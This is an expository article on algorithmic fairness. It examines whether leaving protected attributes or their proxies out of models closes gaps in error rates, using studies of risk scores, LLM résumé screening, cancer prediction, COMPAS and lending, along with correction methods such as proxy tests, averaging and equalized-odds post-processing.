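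The missing outcomes did not explain the racial gap. When Arnold and colleagues refitted the model to represent all defendants instead of only released ones, its average squared error fell by about 12.5%, but the gap hardly changed. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021), an earlier analysis of the same courts, found such gaps in both a regression and a more sophisticated machine learning model, neither of which used race in training.

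Arnold and colleagues call the gap "algorithmic discrimination", a label open to the infra-marginality objection. The average score was 34% for Black defendants and 31% for white defendants, and most of that difference remained among people with the same outcome. A weak predictor would be expected to produce such a gap when misconduct rates differ between groups, and this one was weak. Its average squared error was 0.24, compared with 0.25 for giving every defendant a 50% chance. However, if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, both the criminal records and the new arrests that count as misconduct are distorted. The decomposition shows which inputs produce the gap but can't show why those inputs differ.

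### Résumés with the names removed

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes an Amazon hiring model, reported in 2018, that learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Researchers now test language models with invented résumés that have identical qualifications. Since the candidates are equally suitable, a gap in selection rates is roughly a gap in true positive rates.

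For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for real job listings in Singapore. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to each résumé to hint at one of four ethnicities and one of two sexes, which gave 4,000 variants for 18 language models to judge.

The models could usually infer both ethnicity and sex. Gemini 3 Flash could infer ethnicity from the listed languages alone, but it needed several weak clues together to infer sex. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its score for identifying sex was 0.47 from languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering as well and 0.98 with hobbies.

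Outcomes also differed with the hints. When a model chose between a marked résumé and the same one without the additions, the win rates of the best-treated and worst-treated groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Chinese and Caucasian candidates tended to rank high across models, and Indian and Malay candidates low. Chance would produce some gap between the best and worst of eight groups, but not a similar order across models. Some of the additions, such as a robotics club, might matter to an employer, so Tan and colleagues also ran a test in which only the languages differed. None of the jobs required a particular language, yet the Chinese version won most often in all four models tested.

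Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, got a different result in Australia. They used 620 résumés, all in English, and put hints about background into sentences about community work and interests. Nine models identified the intended background 76% of the time overall, every time when the hints were explicit, and between 9% and 69% of the time when they were faint. But the hints had no detectable effect on screening. Scores for minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

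Chen and Xiao also show that a test can easily create a disparity. When they forced the models to choose between two résumés, one comparison gave a selection ratio of 0.39, which would look like severe discrimination, but the models were mostly picking whichever résumé came first. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared.

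This doesn't undermine the Singapore result, because Tan and colleagues allowed ties and ran every comparison in both orders. The Australian candidates were also so well qualified that most models shortlisted all of them, which left little room for a difference to show. Tan and colleagues gave their candidates small weaknesses to avoid this. However, one of their measures counts how often a group's résumés share the top score for a job, so a one-point difference can mean a lost place on the shortlist. Together, the two studies make it fairly certain that language models can infer background from résumés without names. How much that changes their decisions seems to depend on the model, the cues and how close the decision is.

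The wording of a résumé can also affect a model's output. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked language models, including the now-old GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries from résumés. The résumés kept the names, but in a separate experiment on 300 of them, the researchers varied the descriptions independently of the name and pronouns. Stereotypically male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, and deleting the name would not remove that effect. The effect is not purely one of gender, though, because the descriptions included "technical lead" and "people manager", jobs that an employer might well pay differently.

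Applicants who use a language model to write their résumés may unintentionally add clues to their gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) describes German résumés that ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen models wrote for candidates with the same qualifications but different names. Gender could still be recovered from the text after the researchers anonymized it and made the wording gender-neutral.

### Two cancer models, with and without race

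Medical researchers can often record both race and outcome, and fit the same model with and without race. Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with data on 931,186 women in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*. The model helps decide how often women should have mammograms. A positive prediction means an intermediate or high risk of advanced cancer, and can lead to more screening.

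With race in the model, the true positive rate under annual screening was 75.3% for Black women and 6.1% for Asian women. Without race, the rates were 47.5% and 16.7%, so the gap shrank from 69 points to 31. The false positive rates also moved closer. Advanced cancer is so rare that the false positive rate nearly equals the share of all women flagged, which fell from 58.5% to 24.1% for Black women and rose from 3.4% to 10.2% for Asian women.

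Dropping race narrowed the gaps in error rates, though they remained large. The gaps narrowed mainly because the model missed more cancers in Black women, whose rate of advanced cancer was about twice that of white women. The model without race predicted 61% as many advanced cancers as occurred among annually screened Black women, and 28% too many among Asian women. Its ability to rank women within each group barely changed, so dropping race had much the same effect as raising the risk threshold for Black women and lowering it for Asian women. Kerlikowske and colleagues conclude that race should stay in the model, which makes sense if the aim is to find cancers.

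*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) reports the full set of error rates for 4,230 patients in southern California. Its models predicted whether cancer would return within three years of the start of post-surgery monitoring, and flagged anyone with a predicted risk of at least 5%. The false negative rate is the share of recurrences that a model failed to flag, or 100% minus the true positive rate.

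| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, race left out | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 8.9 |
| False negative rate, race included | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% | 7.6 |
| False positive rate, race left out | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% | 5.6 |
| False positive rate, race included | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% | 17.8 |

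The blind model missed recurrences nearly four times as often in Hispanic patients as in white patients. Cancer returned in 9.5% of white patients and in 12.5% to 13.8% of the other groups, so a model that averages over groups tends to overstate risk for white patients and understate it for the rest.

Khor and colleagues conclude that leaving race out can worsen care for minority patients, but their results are mixed. Including race narrowed the gap in false negative rates only slightly and tripled the gap in false positive rates. Fitting a separate model to each group cut the false negative gap to 1.2 points but widened the false positive gap to 24.1. Which model looks fairest depends on how one weighs the two errors, and Khor and colleagues consider a missed recurrence far worse than an unnecessary test. The numbers are also small. Only about 60 Asian or Pacific Islander patients had a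 recurrence, so false negative rates of 10.0% and 1.6% correspond to roughly six patients and one.

### The case for leaving the attribute out

In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) argue that a model with access to the protected attribute can exaggerate the differences between groups, and that dropping the attribute often barely reduces accuracy. They measure the gap between groups' selection rates, so their results bear directly on demographic parity but only indirectly on equalized odds.

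Part of the argument concerns logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total $z$ into a probability:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If sex is one of the features, the model adds the same amount to $z$ for every man, whatever his other features. That amount changes the probability most near 0.5, where the curve $\sigma$ is steepest. Suppose a man and a woman with identical, excellent records get probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90. Their values of $z$ are 2.94 and 2.20, a difference of about 0.75. A woman with a middling record and $z = 0$ gets a probability of 0.50, while a man with the same record has $z = 0.75$ and gets 0.68. The model therefore produces a difference of 18 points at the usual cut-off, compared with 5 points near the top, whether or not the real difference is that large among people with middling records.

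Höltgen and Oliver used New York census data to predict who earns at least $50,000. A logistic regression on education and sex selected 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women. A regression on education alone selected 38.9% of men and 44.9% of women, because a larger share of the women had advanced degrees. Accuracy fell from 70.0% to 69.9%.

They then ran larger tests on two sets of US census records, one on income and one on employment, and on 69,372 Swiss jobseekers. Each census test included 1.4 to 3.2 million people. They used both logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible method. The protected attributes were sex and race in the American data, and gender and citizenship in the Swiss data. Blind models lost less than 1% of their accuracy in every test and sometimes gained a little. The gap in selection rates shrank by 15% to 80%, with a reduction of around 20% for race.

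Accuracy held up because the decisions that changed were mostly close calls. If someone has a 48% chance of earning $50,000, predicting that they will is wrong 52% of the time, only four percentage points more often than predicting that they won't. A model can reverse many decisions like this with little loss of accuracy. Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" when many models are about equally accurate but make different decisions.

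Höltgen and Oliver's practical example is an Austrian system for sorting jobseekers, designed to reserve expensive training for people with middling prospects. Its published model subtracted points for being a woman, and more for having care obligations, which it counted only for women. It put 5% of women and 3% of men in the group whose prospects were considered too poor for training. Defenders said the model reflected real chances in the labour market. The system provoked a legal and political dispute, and Austria had not put it into practice when Höltgen and Oliver wrote about it.

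The researchers didn't have the Austrian data, so they rebuilt the set-up with Swiss records. Gradient-boosted trees that used gender put 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in the bottom group. Without gender, the figures were 6.1% and 4.5%, and the AUC fell only from 0.700 to 0.697. For logistic regression, the gap fell from 0.7 points to 0.2 with no loss of AUC. Using gender in such a model would be hard to justify on grounds of accuracy.

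McNamara's formula shows part of the effect on error rates, because a selection gap larger than the base-rate gap guarantees a violation of equalized odds. In the income data, the logistic regression that used sex had a selection gap far above the 15-point gap in base rates, so it violated equalized odds. After sex was dropped, the size of the selection gap no longer guaranteed a violation. But the New York model that used only education still violated equalized odds, this time in women's favour, because it selected more women than men even though more men earn over $50,000.

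Höltgen and Oliver recommend building the model with and without the protected attribute, and requiring a good reason for using it. They do not claim that leaving it out is enough for fairness. One good reason might be that the attribute changes which patients get a useful test, as it did in the breast cancer model.

### COMPAS, advertisements and mortgages

COMPAS, the score for criminal defendants that Chouldechova studied, is the best-known blind model with unequal error rates. Race is not one of its inputs. ProPublica's 2016 article *Machine Bias* compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among people with no new offence on record, 44.9% of Black and 23.5% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among people with a new offence on record, 28.0% of Black and 47.7% of white defendants had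 received a low score.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score meant about the same thing for both groups. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sets of figures are correct, and Chouldechova's equation connects them. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those base rates, if the two groups had the same positive predictive value and true positive rate, their false positive rates would differ by a factor of 1.6. The actual factor was 1.9, so the base rates account for much of the disparity but not all of it.

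Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its data, which made the reoffending rates too high and distorted the predictive values. Error rates are calculated separately for people who reoffended and people who didn't, so the extra reoffenders didn't change them. As in New York, though, the records also depend on whom the police catch.

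Facebook's advertising tools allow an unusually clean before-and-after comparison, though not of error rates. One of them, Lookalike Audiences, takes an advertiser's list of people and finds other users who resemble them. To settle a lawsuit in 2019, Facebook built a version for housing, credit and job advertisements, called Special Ad Audiences. It ignored age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, zip code and a field called "interested in". This removed several likely proxies along with the protected attributes.

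Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both tools lists of 10,000 New York voters and ran the same advertisement to each resulting audience. When the list contained only women, the original tool's audience was 96.1% women and the blind tool's was 91.2%. When the list contained only men, the audiences were over 99% and over 95% men. Age followed the same pattern. The researchers had to estimate race by another method, and found that the blind tool's audiences could also be skewed by race.

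This is a nearly pure case of proxy use. If everyone on a list is a woman, gender is one of the main things its members share, so a tool that searches for similar people will find more women through their online behavior. The experiment can't test equalized odds because it has no true outcome $Y$, such as who would have been good at an advertised job. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Facebook's parent company, Meta, stopped using the blind tool for housing advertisements and built a new system to reduce disparities in who sees them. The Justice Department later announced that a court would oversee Meta's compliance through June 27, 2026.

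In mortgage lending, a disparity can grow even when a model does little to infer race. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compares predictions of default on US mortgages from traditional statistical models and from machine learning. Switching to machine learning was less likely to lower the predicted risk for Black and Hispanic borrowers than for others. The paper considers two explanations: the new model might be reconstructing race from other features, which it calls triangulation, or fitting more complicated relationships between the permitted features and default, which it calls flexibility.

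To separate the two, they gave the traditional models each borrower's race and measured how much this improved their predictions. It helped only a little, so a machine learning model can't be getting most of its advantage by reconstructing race. They attribute the changes mainly to flexibility. As with Alcarva's neural network, the more accurate model had a wider disparity, but in the mortgage data there is evidence that proxies for race were a minor part of the reason. The study compares predicted risks and interest rates, so it doesn't show whether the gaps in error rates also grew.

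### When the recorded outcome is a poor stand-in

In all these cases except the advertisements, the model was built to predict roughly the right outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial algorithm that was built to predict the wrong one. Hospitals used it to choose patients for a programme of extra care meant for people with complex health needs. The algorithm excluded race. It predicted each patient's future medical costs and treated high cost as a sign of poor health.

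At one large hospital, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The hospital spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The score still predicted cost about equally well for both groups.

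Cost stood in for the outcome, illness, rather than for the protected attribute as zip code does, so deleting features doesn't fix the problem. Suppose two groups each have 200 seriously ill patients. Of these, 160 in group 0 but only 100 in group 1 have high costs, because the rest can't easily get to a doctor. Nobody who isn't seriously ill has high costs. An algorithm that predicts high cost perfectly would flag 160 people in group 0 and 100 in group 1. Measured against cost, its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. Measured against illness, its true positive rate is 80% in group 0 and 50% in group 1.

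An auditor who used the developer's definition of the outcome would therefore pass this algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the problem only because they had separate records of patients' health. They estimated that choosing patients by health need would raise the share of Black patients in the automatic-enrolment group from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. Without adding race to the model, it reduced Black patients' excess of chronic conditions at a given score by 84%.

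## Removing or altering the proxies as well

A developer who knows that zip code can stand in for race may decide to delete both. American lenders have long done something similar. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how lenders check their models for discrimination. Most firms first check whether each feature has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, then look for features that correlate strongly with a protected attribute. Many keep green, yellow and red lists, in which green features have a defensible link to credit, yellow ones need more study and red ones are banned from models.

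### What deleting zip code changes

In the two-zip-code town, the lender approved 80% of repayers in group 0 and 20% in group 1. Suppose its files record which of two bank branches each applicant uses. The branch matches an applicant's group 70% of the time, and within each group it is unrelated to zip code. As long as the model has zip code, adding the branch changes no decisions. For example, an applicant from the north who uses the branch associated with group 1 still has a 63% chance of belonging to group 0, which gives a score of 0.83, above the cut-off of 0.80.

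Once the lender deletes zip code, the scores depend only on the branch and become 0.84 and 0.76. The true positive rates become 70% and 30%, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to 40. If the branch had matched group membership as closely as zip code did, the gap would have stayed at 60.

Deleting proxies can also widen the gap. In the savings example, better features let the lender give everyone a score of 0.95 or 0.05, which cut the gaps in error rates from 27 points to about 5. Those features would correlate with group, because repayment does. A compliance officer who deleted them for that reason and left only savings would bring back the 27-point gaps. In an article on algorithmic credit pricing, the legal scholar Talia Gillis (2022) warns that exclusion may be ineffective and may increase disparities, and she illustrates the problem with a hypothetical lender.

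Some proxies would never appear on a red list. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (Charpentier, 2022) describes how someone searched anonymised New York taxi records for drivers who were inactive at Muslim prayer times, and quickly found four. A developer who deleted religion from those records would probably have kept the trip times.

### Experiments that remove features

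In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) used two feature sets in models that predict income from the Adult census data. The first left out gender and marital status and had 13 features. The second also left out age, race and every feature that correlated above 0.35 with any of these four attributes, so only six remained: education, occupation, type of employer, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours.

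A classifier could still guess gender from those six. Its AUC fell only from 0.94 to about 0.80. The income models changed as follows.

| Model | Accuracy, 13 features | Accuracy, 6 features | Gap in true positive rates, 13 features (points) | Gap, 6 features (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81.0% | 73.7% | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Decision tree | 81.6% | 80.2% | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Support-vector machine | 85.4% | 80.6% | 6.4 | 3.5 |
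| LightGBM | 86.6% | 83.7% | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| XGBoost | 87.0% | 83.8% | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| Random forest | 85.3% | 82.7% | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| Neural network | 84.9% | 81.6% | 5.3 | 1.7 |

All seven models lost accuracy. The gap between men and women shrank in four of them and grew in three. The test data contained only about 160 women who earned over $50,000, so a change of four points in any single row could easily be chance. But taken together, the rows don't suggest that deleting half the features reliably closes the gap.

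Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, removed features one at a time, each time choosing the one most correlated with the protected attribute, until a classifier could no longer predict the attribute. In the Adult data, removing only the top proxy for marital status sharply reduced an initial 36-point gap in true positive rates. In a set of US employment records, removing the top proxy for race barely changed a 5-point gap. The paper measured proxy strength by the classifier's AUC. The classifier predicted marital status almost perfectly from the Adult data (an AUC of 0.99) but predicted race poorly from the employment records (0.68), so there was less proxy information to remove from those records.

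However, strong proxies don't always come with large gaps. Chest X-rays predicted a patient's sex almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998, but the true positive rates of a model that detected disease from them differed by only 1 point between the sexes. In the COMPAS data, the features predicted race with an AUC of only 0.69, yet the gap was 17 points.

Removing proxies helped most when the training records were biased. Ceccon and colleagues relabelled 20% of the high-earning women in the Adult training data as low earners, then tested the model on correct records. The gap between men and women rose from 8 points to 21, and relabelling all the high-earning women raised it to 55. The more proxies for gender they removed, the less the false labels widened the gap, because a model can learn to underestimate women's earnings only if it can distinguish women from men.

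Without strong proxies for the protected attribute, false labels for one group also harm the others. When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled every Black non-reoffender in the COMPAS training data as a reoffender, the share of non-reoffenders whom the model correctly identified fell from 68% to 7% among Black defendants and from 85% to 22% among white defendants, whose labels were correct. The gap between the groups hardly changed, from 17 to 15 percentage points, but the model now misclassified most non-reoffenders in both.

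Evidence from lending is less favourable to deletion. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, asked technology companies to make credit models less discriminatory. Two responses recommended dropping the features that contributed most to disparities. Dropping them did not make the models significantly fairer, and it made them much less accurate. Automated searches that considered fairness while building the model did better. The study compared approval rates and average scores between groups, so it doesn't show what happened to error rates.

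### How to find a proxy

The usual screening tools average over the whole population. Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Mutual information also picks up curved relationships, by measuring how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;A) = \sum_{x,a} P(x,a)\,\log\frac{P(x,a)}{P(x)\,P(a)}.$$

The factor $P(x,a)$ weights each combination by how common it is, so a feature value that identifies someone's group almost perfectly adds little to the total if few people have it.

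Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, demonstrates the problem with 10,000 simulated people, 20% of whom belong to the group. The share of group members rises smoothly with the first feature, reaching about 83% in its top tenth, and the feature's correlation with membership is 0.57. A second feature has the same concentration of members in a single tenth near the middle of its range, but its correlation is only 0.02. The third is a yes-or-no feature present in 1% of people, about 83% of whom are in the group. Its mutual information with membership is 0.009, compared with 0.204 for the first feature. A flexible model could use all three.

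Sharma's test looks for the most revealing region of a feature, where a region might be one category or a tenth of the population. It flags the feature if the share of group members there reaches a threshold $T$. To set the threshold, Sharma starts from Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(A=a \mid X \in R)}{P(A \ne a \mid X \in R)} = B \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Here $R$ is the region and $\pi$ is the group's share of the population. The Bayes factor $B$ is how many times as common the region is among members as among everyone else. Choosing a value of $B$ and solving for the share of members gives

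$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}.$$

With $B=19$, the threshold $T$ is $9.5/10 = 95\%$ for a group that makes up half the population and $0.57/1.54$, or about 37%, for a group that makes up 3%. A flat threshold of 95% would be much too lenient towards proxies for the small group, because a proxy would need a Bayes factor of about 614 to reach it.

With $B=19$, the test flags "husband" and "wife" in the Adult data as proxies for sex, along with work in private households, where 94% of 242 people are women. It also flags several countries of birth as proxies for being Asian or Pacific Islander, including China (98% of 122 people) and Japan (58% of 92). Mutual information ranks birth in the United States above all of these countries, although only 1% of the US-born people in the data are Asian or Pacific Islander.

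Shares from small regions are noisy, and the largest of many noisy shares is likely to be too high. Sharma therefore recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the raw share. The lender chooses $B$, and could look at the Bayes factors of features it already considers acceptable, such as credit scores.

That choice determines whether zip code passes the test in the two-zip-code town. Each zip code is 80% one group, so its Bayes factor is 4. It would fail at $B=3$, where the threshold is 75%, and pass at $B=19$, even though it produces a 60-point gap in error rates. Savings in the other example have a Bayes factor of 2.3. The test doesn't use the outcome, so it can't show that zip code predicts repayment only through group membership while savings predict it directly.

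It also examines one feature at a time, a limitation that Sharma acknowledges. The weak features described earlier, which are true of 60% of one group and 40% of the other, each have a Bayes factor of only 1.5. All 101 of them would pass at $B=3$, but together they identify a person's group 98% of the time.

### Altering a feature instead of deleting it

A flagged feature may still be useful. Length of credit history, for example, can reveal that an applicant is old, but it also helps predict repayment. Sharma suggests that a lender could cap it, so that very long histories no longer stand out. His general method learns a correction for each person from the other features, which have passed the test:

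$$x_{\text{adjusted}} = x + g(\text{other features}).$$

Training chooses $g$ to minimise both the feature's highest concentration of group members and the size of the corrections, with a weight setting the balance between them. The highest concentration jumps as people move from one region to another, so it is hard to optimise directly. Sharma therefore spreads each person smoothly over neighbouring regions and replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation. Training requires data on group membership, but the finished method doesn't.

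In simulations, the adjustment reduced the highest concentration by 35% to 72%, and every flagged feature then passed the test. Where the original feature was a strong predictor, the adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of the original's improvement in AUC.

Sharma also tried the method on 2018 census data from California. At $B=3$, the test flagged education as a proxy for the category "some other race", which made up 11.7% of the data but at least 29% of people without a high-school diploma. Deleting education lowered the AUC of an income model from 0.896 to 0.887. Adjusting it with a neural network kept between 51% and 89% of that difference, depending on how strongly the method favoured small corrections. Random noise did much worse, keeping only about a tenth of the difference while lowering the category's highest concentration from 29% to 26%, whereas an adjustment that lowered it to 24%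 kept 89%.

These results have a weakness that the test can't detect. The model receives both the adjusted feature and all the features used to calculate the correction, so a flexible enough model could learn the correction, subtract it and recover the original feature exactly. The full set of features therefore reveals as much about group membership as before, and some of the accuracy that the method preserves may come from undoing the adjustment. Sharma reports AUC and concentration but not error rates by group, so the effect on equalized odds is unknown. He works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

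Datta and colleagues alter the model instead of the data. When their software finds a calculation inside the model that acts as a proxy, a person judges whether its use is acceptable. If it isn't, the software removes the calculation. A lender can then keep zip code for harmless purposes, but the method requires access to the model's internals.

### Averaging out the attribute

Another approach uses the protected attribute in training to keep other features from standing in for it. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a version of this, and Mathias Lindholm and co-authors developed the idea for insurance prices. The developer first fits a model with both $X$ and $A$, then averages its predictions over the groups in fixed proportions:

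$$h(x) = \sum_a E[Y \mid X=x, A=a]\;P(A=a).$$

An ordinary blind score weights each group by $P(A=a \mid X=x)$ instead of $P(A=a)$. Zip code changes the score in the segregated town through this weight, which counts a northern applicant as 80% group 0. Averaging gives every applicant the same half-and-half mixture of groups, so everyone scores $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.80$. In the regression version, averaging leaves zip code's own coefficient $\beta$ and removes $\gamma\delta$, the part it had picked up from race.

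Everyone in the town now has the same score, so the lender can't treat the groups differently, but only because zip code had no effect of its own on repayment. Suppose that living in the north raises the repayment rate by 3 percentage points in both groups, to 93% in group 0 and 73% in group 1. The averaged scores are then 0.83 in the north and 0.80 in the south, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 for the blind model. With a cut-off of 0.82, both models approve everyone in the north and nobody in the south, so both have true positive rates of about 81% in group 0 and 21% in group 1.

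Averaging makes no difference in the savings example, because savings predict repayment equally well in both groups. The true positive rates remain 90% and 63%. Averaging also leaves the first aptitude test unchanged, because people who pass get a score of 0.75 either way. The method removes from the score what a feature reveals about group membership, but each group's error rates also depend on how common the feature is among its members with the same outcome.

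In practice, the effect of the attribute can be hard to separate from the effects of its proxies. Gillis (2024), in *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, examines a related method that trains a model with race or sex and then gives everyone the same value for it. This works only if training has correctly estimated the attribute's own effect. When many features are correlated and the training method limits how much weight they can receive, how the model divides weight among them can be unstable. A model might assign much of the effect of race to zip code, and that part would remain after everyone received the same value for race. Gillis finds that such differences in how models divide weight lead to meaningful differences in outcomes.

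### Making the data independent of group

Developers can also transform all the features together, so that no classifier can infer a person's group from the result. *Fair mapping* (Gambs, 2022) reviews several ways to do this. One represents each person by their similarity to a set of prototypes, each equally likely to represent a member of either group. Another, the Disparate Impact Remover, moves the groups' distributions towards an intermediate one. This can produce unrealistic records, such as a person with a high-school education who appears to have a PhD.

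Gambs instead changes only the records of disadvantaged groups, so that they resemble those of the privileged group. One neural network alters the records while another is trained to predict which group they came from. After training, the method doesn't need to know anyone's group. In the experiments, it hid group membership and reduced gaps in both selection rates and error rates.

However, transforming the data can't generally eliminate both gaps. If the transformation succeeds completely, every model built on the new data satisfies demographic parity. By the earlier theorem, no informative prediction can then satisfy equalized odds when base rates are unequal.

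In the savings example, altering the proxy can help at first and then go too far. Initially, 70% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 have savings on record. Suppose the developer changes "savings" to "no savings" for some randomly chosen people in group 0, and does the reverse for the same number in group 1. The lender approves everyone whose altered record shows savings.

| Records changed per 1,000 people in each group | Approved, group 0 and group 1 | True positive rate, group 0 and group 1 | False positive rate, group 0 and group 1 |
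|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70%, 30% | 90%, 63% | 37%, 10% |
| 150 | 55%, 45% | 71%, 71% | 29%, 29% |
| 200 | 50%, 50% | 65%, 74% | 26%, 35% |

Changing 150 records in each group equalizes the error rates almost exactly, but the altered records still carry some information about group membership. Changing another 50 makes the records independent of group and reverses both error-rate gaps. A developer who wants equalized odds should therefore aim for predictions that are independent of group among people with the same outcome. Training can include this constraint directly.

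### Which change helps which failure

Each of the three invented examples shows one of the three ways a blind model can fail. Each has only one feature, so deleting it leaves the lender or employer with no information and makes the error rates trivially equal. The other two methods give the following true positive rates for group 0 and group 1.

| Reason for the gap | Blind model | Attribute averaged out | Feature made independent of group |
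|---|---|---|---|
| The aptitude test predicts differently in each group | 90%, 60% | 90%, 60% | 90%, 60% |
| Zip code stands in for group | 80%, 20% | Equal | Equal |
| Savings are more common in one group | 90%, 63% | 90%, 63% | 65%, 74% |

Only the zip code problem is really about proxies, and both methods solve it. The aptitude test is already independent of group, so neither method has any group information to remove. Altering savings to hide group membership narrows the gap but reverses its direction, and deleting savings would leave the lender with no way to tell who will repay.

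Real features usually combine these problems in unknown proportions, which may be why the gap shrank for some of Cornacchia and colleagues' models and grew for others. Removing proxies is most promising when they are strong and there is reason to distrust the training labels, as in the experiments with relabelled women. Even then, a developer has to measure error rates before and after each change, because how well a feature predicts group membership doesn't determine how removing it will affect those rates.

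## Methods that equalize error rates, and what they cost

A lender can also target error rates directly, either by adjusting a finished model's decisions or by making equal error rates part of the training. Both need records of people's groups at some stage, and both usually lose some accuracy.

### Adjusting the decisions of a finished model

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds together with a way to achieve it, which they call post-processing. The lender leaves its model alone and adds a final step that uses only the model's prediction and the applicant's group. Within each group, this step approves a share $q_1$ of the people the model would approve and a share $q_0$ of the people it would decline, choosing at random. If the model's rates in that group are TPR and FPR, the new rates are

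$$\text{TPR}' = q_1\,\text{TPR} + q_0(1-\text{TPR}), \qquad \text{FPR}' = q_1\,\text{FPR} + q_0(1-\text{FPR}).$$

A graph with the false positive rate along the bottom and the true positive rate up the side shows which rates are possible for each group. Following the model exactly puts the group at its original point, (FPR, TPR). Approving nobody puts it at (0, 0), approving everybody at (1, 1), and reversing every decision at (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR). Other choices of $q_1$ and $q_0$ reach every point of the parallelogram with these four corners, and nothing outside it. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the lender picks the point in both parallelograms where errors cost least. Because the cost is linear in the shares, a linear program can find that point.

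In the savings example, savings were more common in group 0, so the lender's model puts that group above and to the right of group 1 on the graph. Refusing some of group 0's savers at random moves that group down a straight line towards (0, 0), while approving some people without savings in group 1 moves that group up a line towards (1, 1). The lines cross at a false positive rate of 29% and a true positive rate of 71%. To reach that point, the lender approves 79% of group 0's savers, all of group 1's savers and 21% of the people in group 1 who have no savings.

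| | Group 0, before | Group 0, after | Group 1, before | Group 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 90% | 71% | 63% | 71% |
| False positive rate | 37% | 29% | 10% | 29% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 71% | 80% | 71% |

In effect, the lender moves about 150 loans from one group to the other. Of the 150 savers in group 0 who lose a loan, 120 would have repaid, while 30 of the 150 people in group 1 who gain one will repay. Approved applicants in the two groups also no longer repay at the same rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a similar case with a risk score. Equalizing the error rates there lowers accuracy only from 75.1% to 72.9%, but the share of "high-risk" labels that prove correct falls from 68.5% to 53.9% in one group.

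The best common point depends on what errors cost. Suppose a default costs the lender three times what a repaid loan earns. Lending to savers is still profitable, because four repay for each one who defaults. But at the common point the lender would approve 71 repayers for every 29 defaulters and lose money. No other common point would make a profit, so the cheapest way for this lender to satisfy equalized odds would be to stop lending.

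The correction reduces accuracy less when the lender has better information. With the features that let the lender score everyone at 0.95 or 0.05, the same procedure would lower accuracy from 95% to 92%.

### Choosing cut-offs from a full score

A score with many values gives the lender more options than a yes-or-no prediction. Each cut-off corresponds to one point on a group's ROC curve, and choosing at random between two cut-offs can reach any point on the straight line between their two points. The lender can therefore reach any point between the diagonal and the group's curve, with straight lines bridging any dents in the curve. Equalized odds requires the same point for every group, so the lender can use only points that lie under every group's curve, and the group with the lowest curve sets the limit.

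In practice, achieving equalized odds by adjusting cut-offs usually means setting two for each group. The lender approves everyone above the upper cut-off, nobody below the lower one, and people in between with a fixed probability. If the score varies continuously, equal opportunity requires only one cut-off per group and no randomization.

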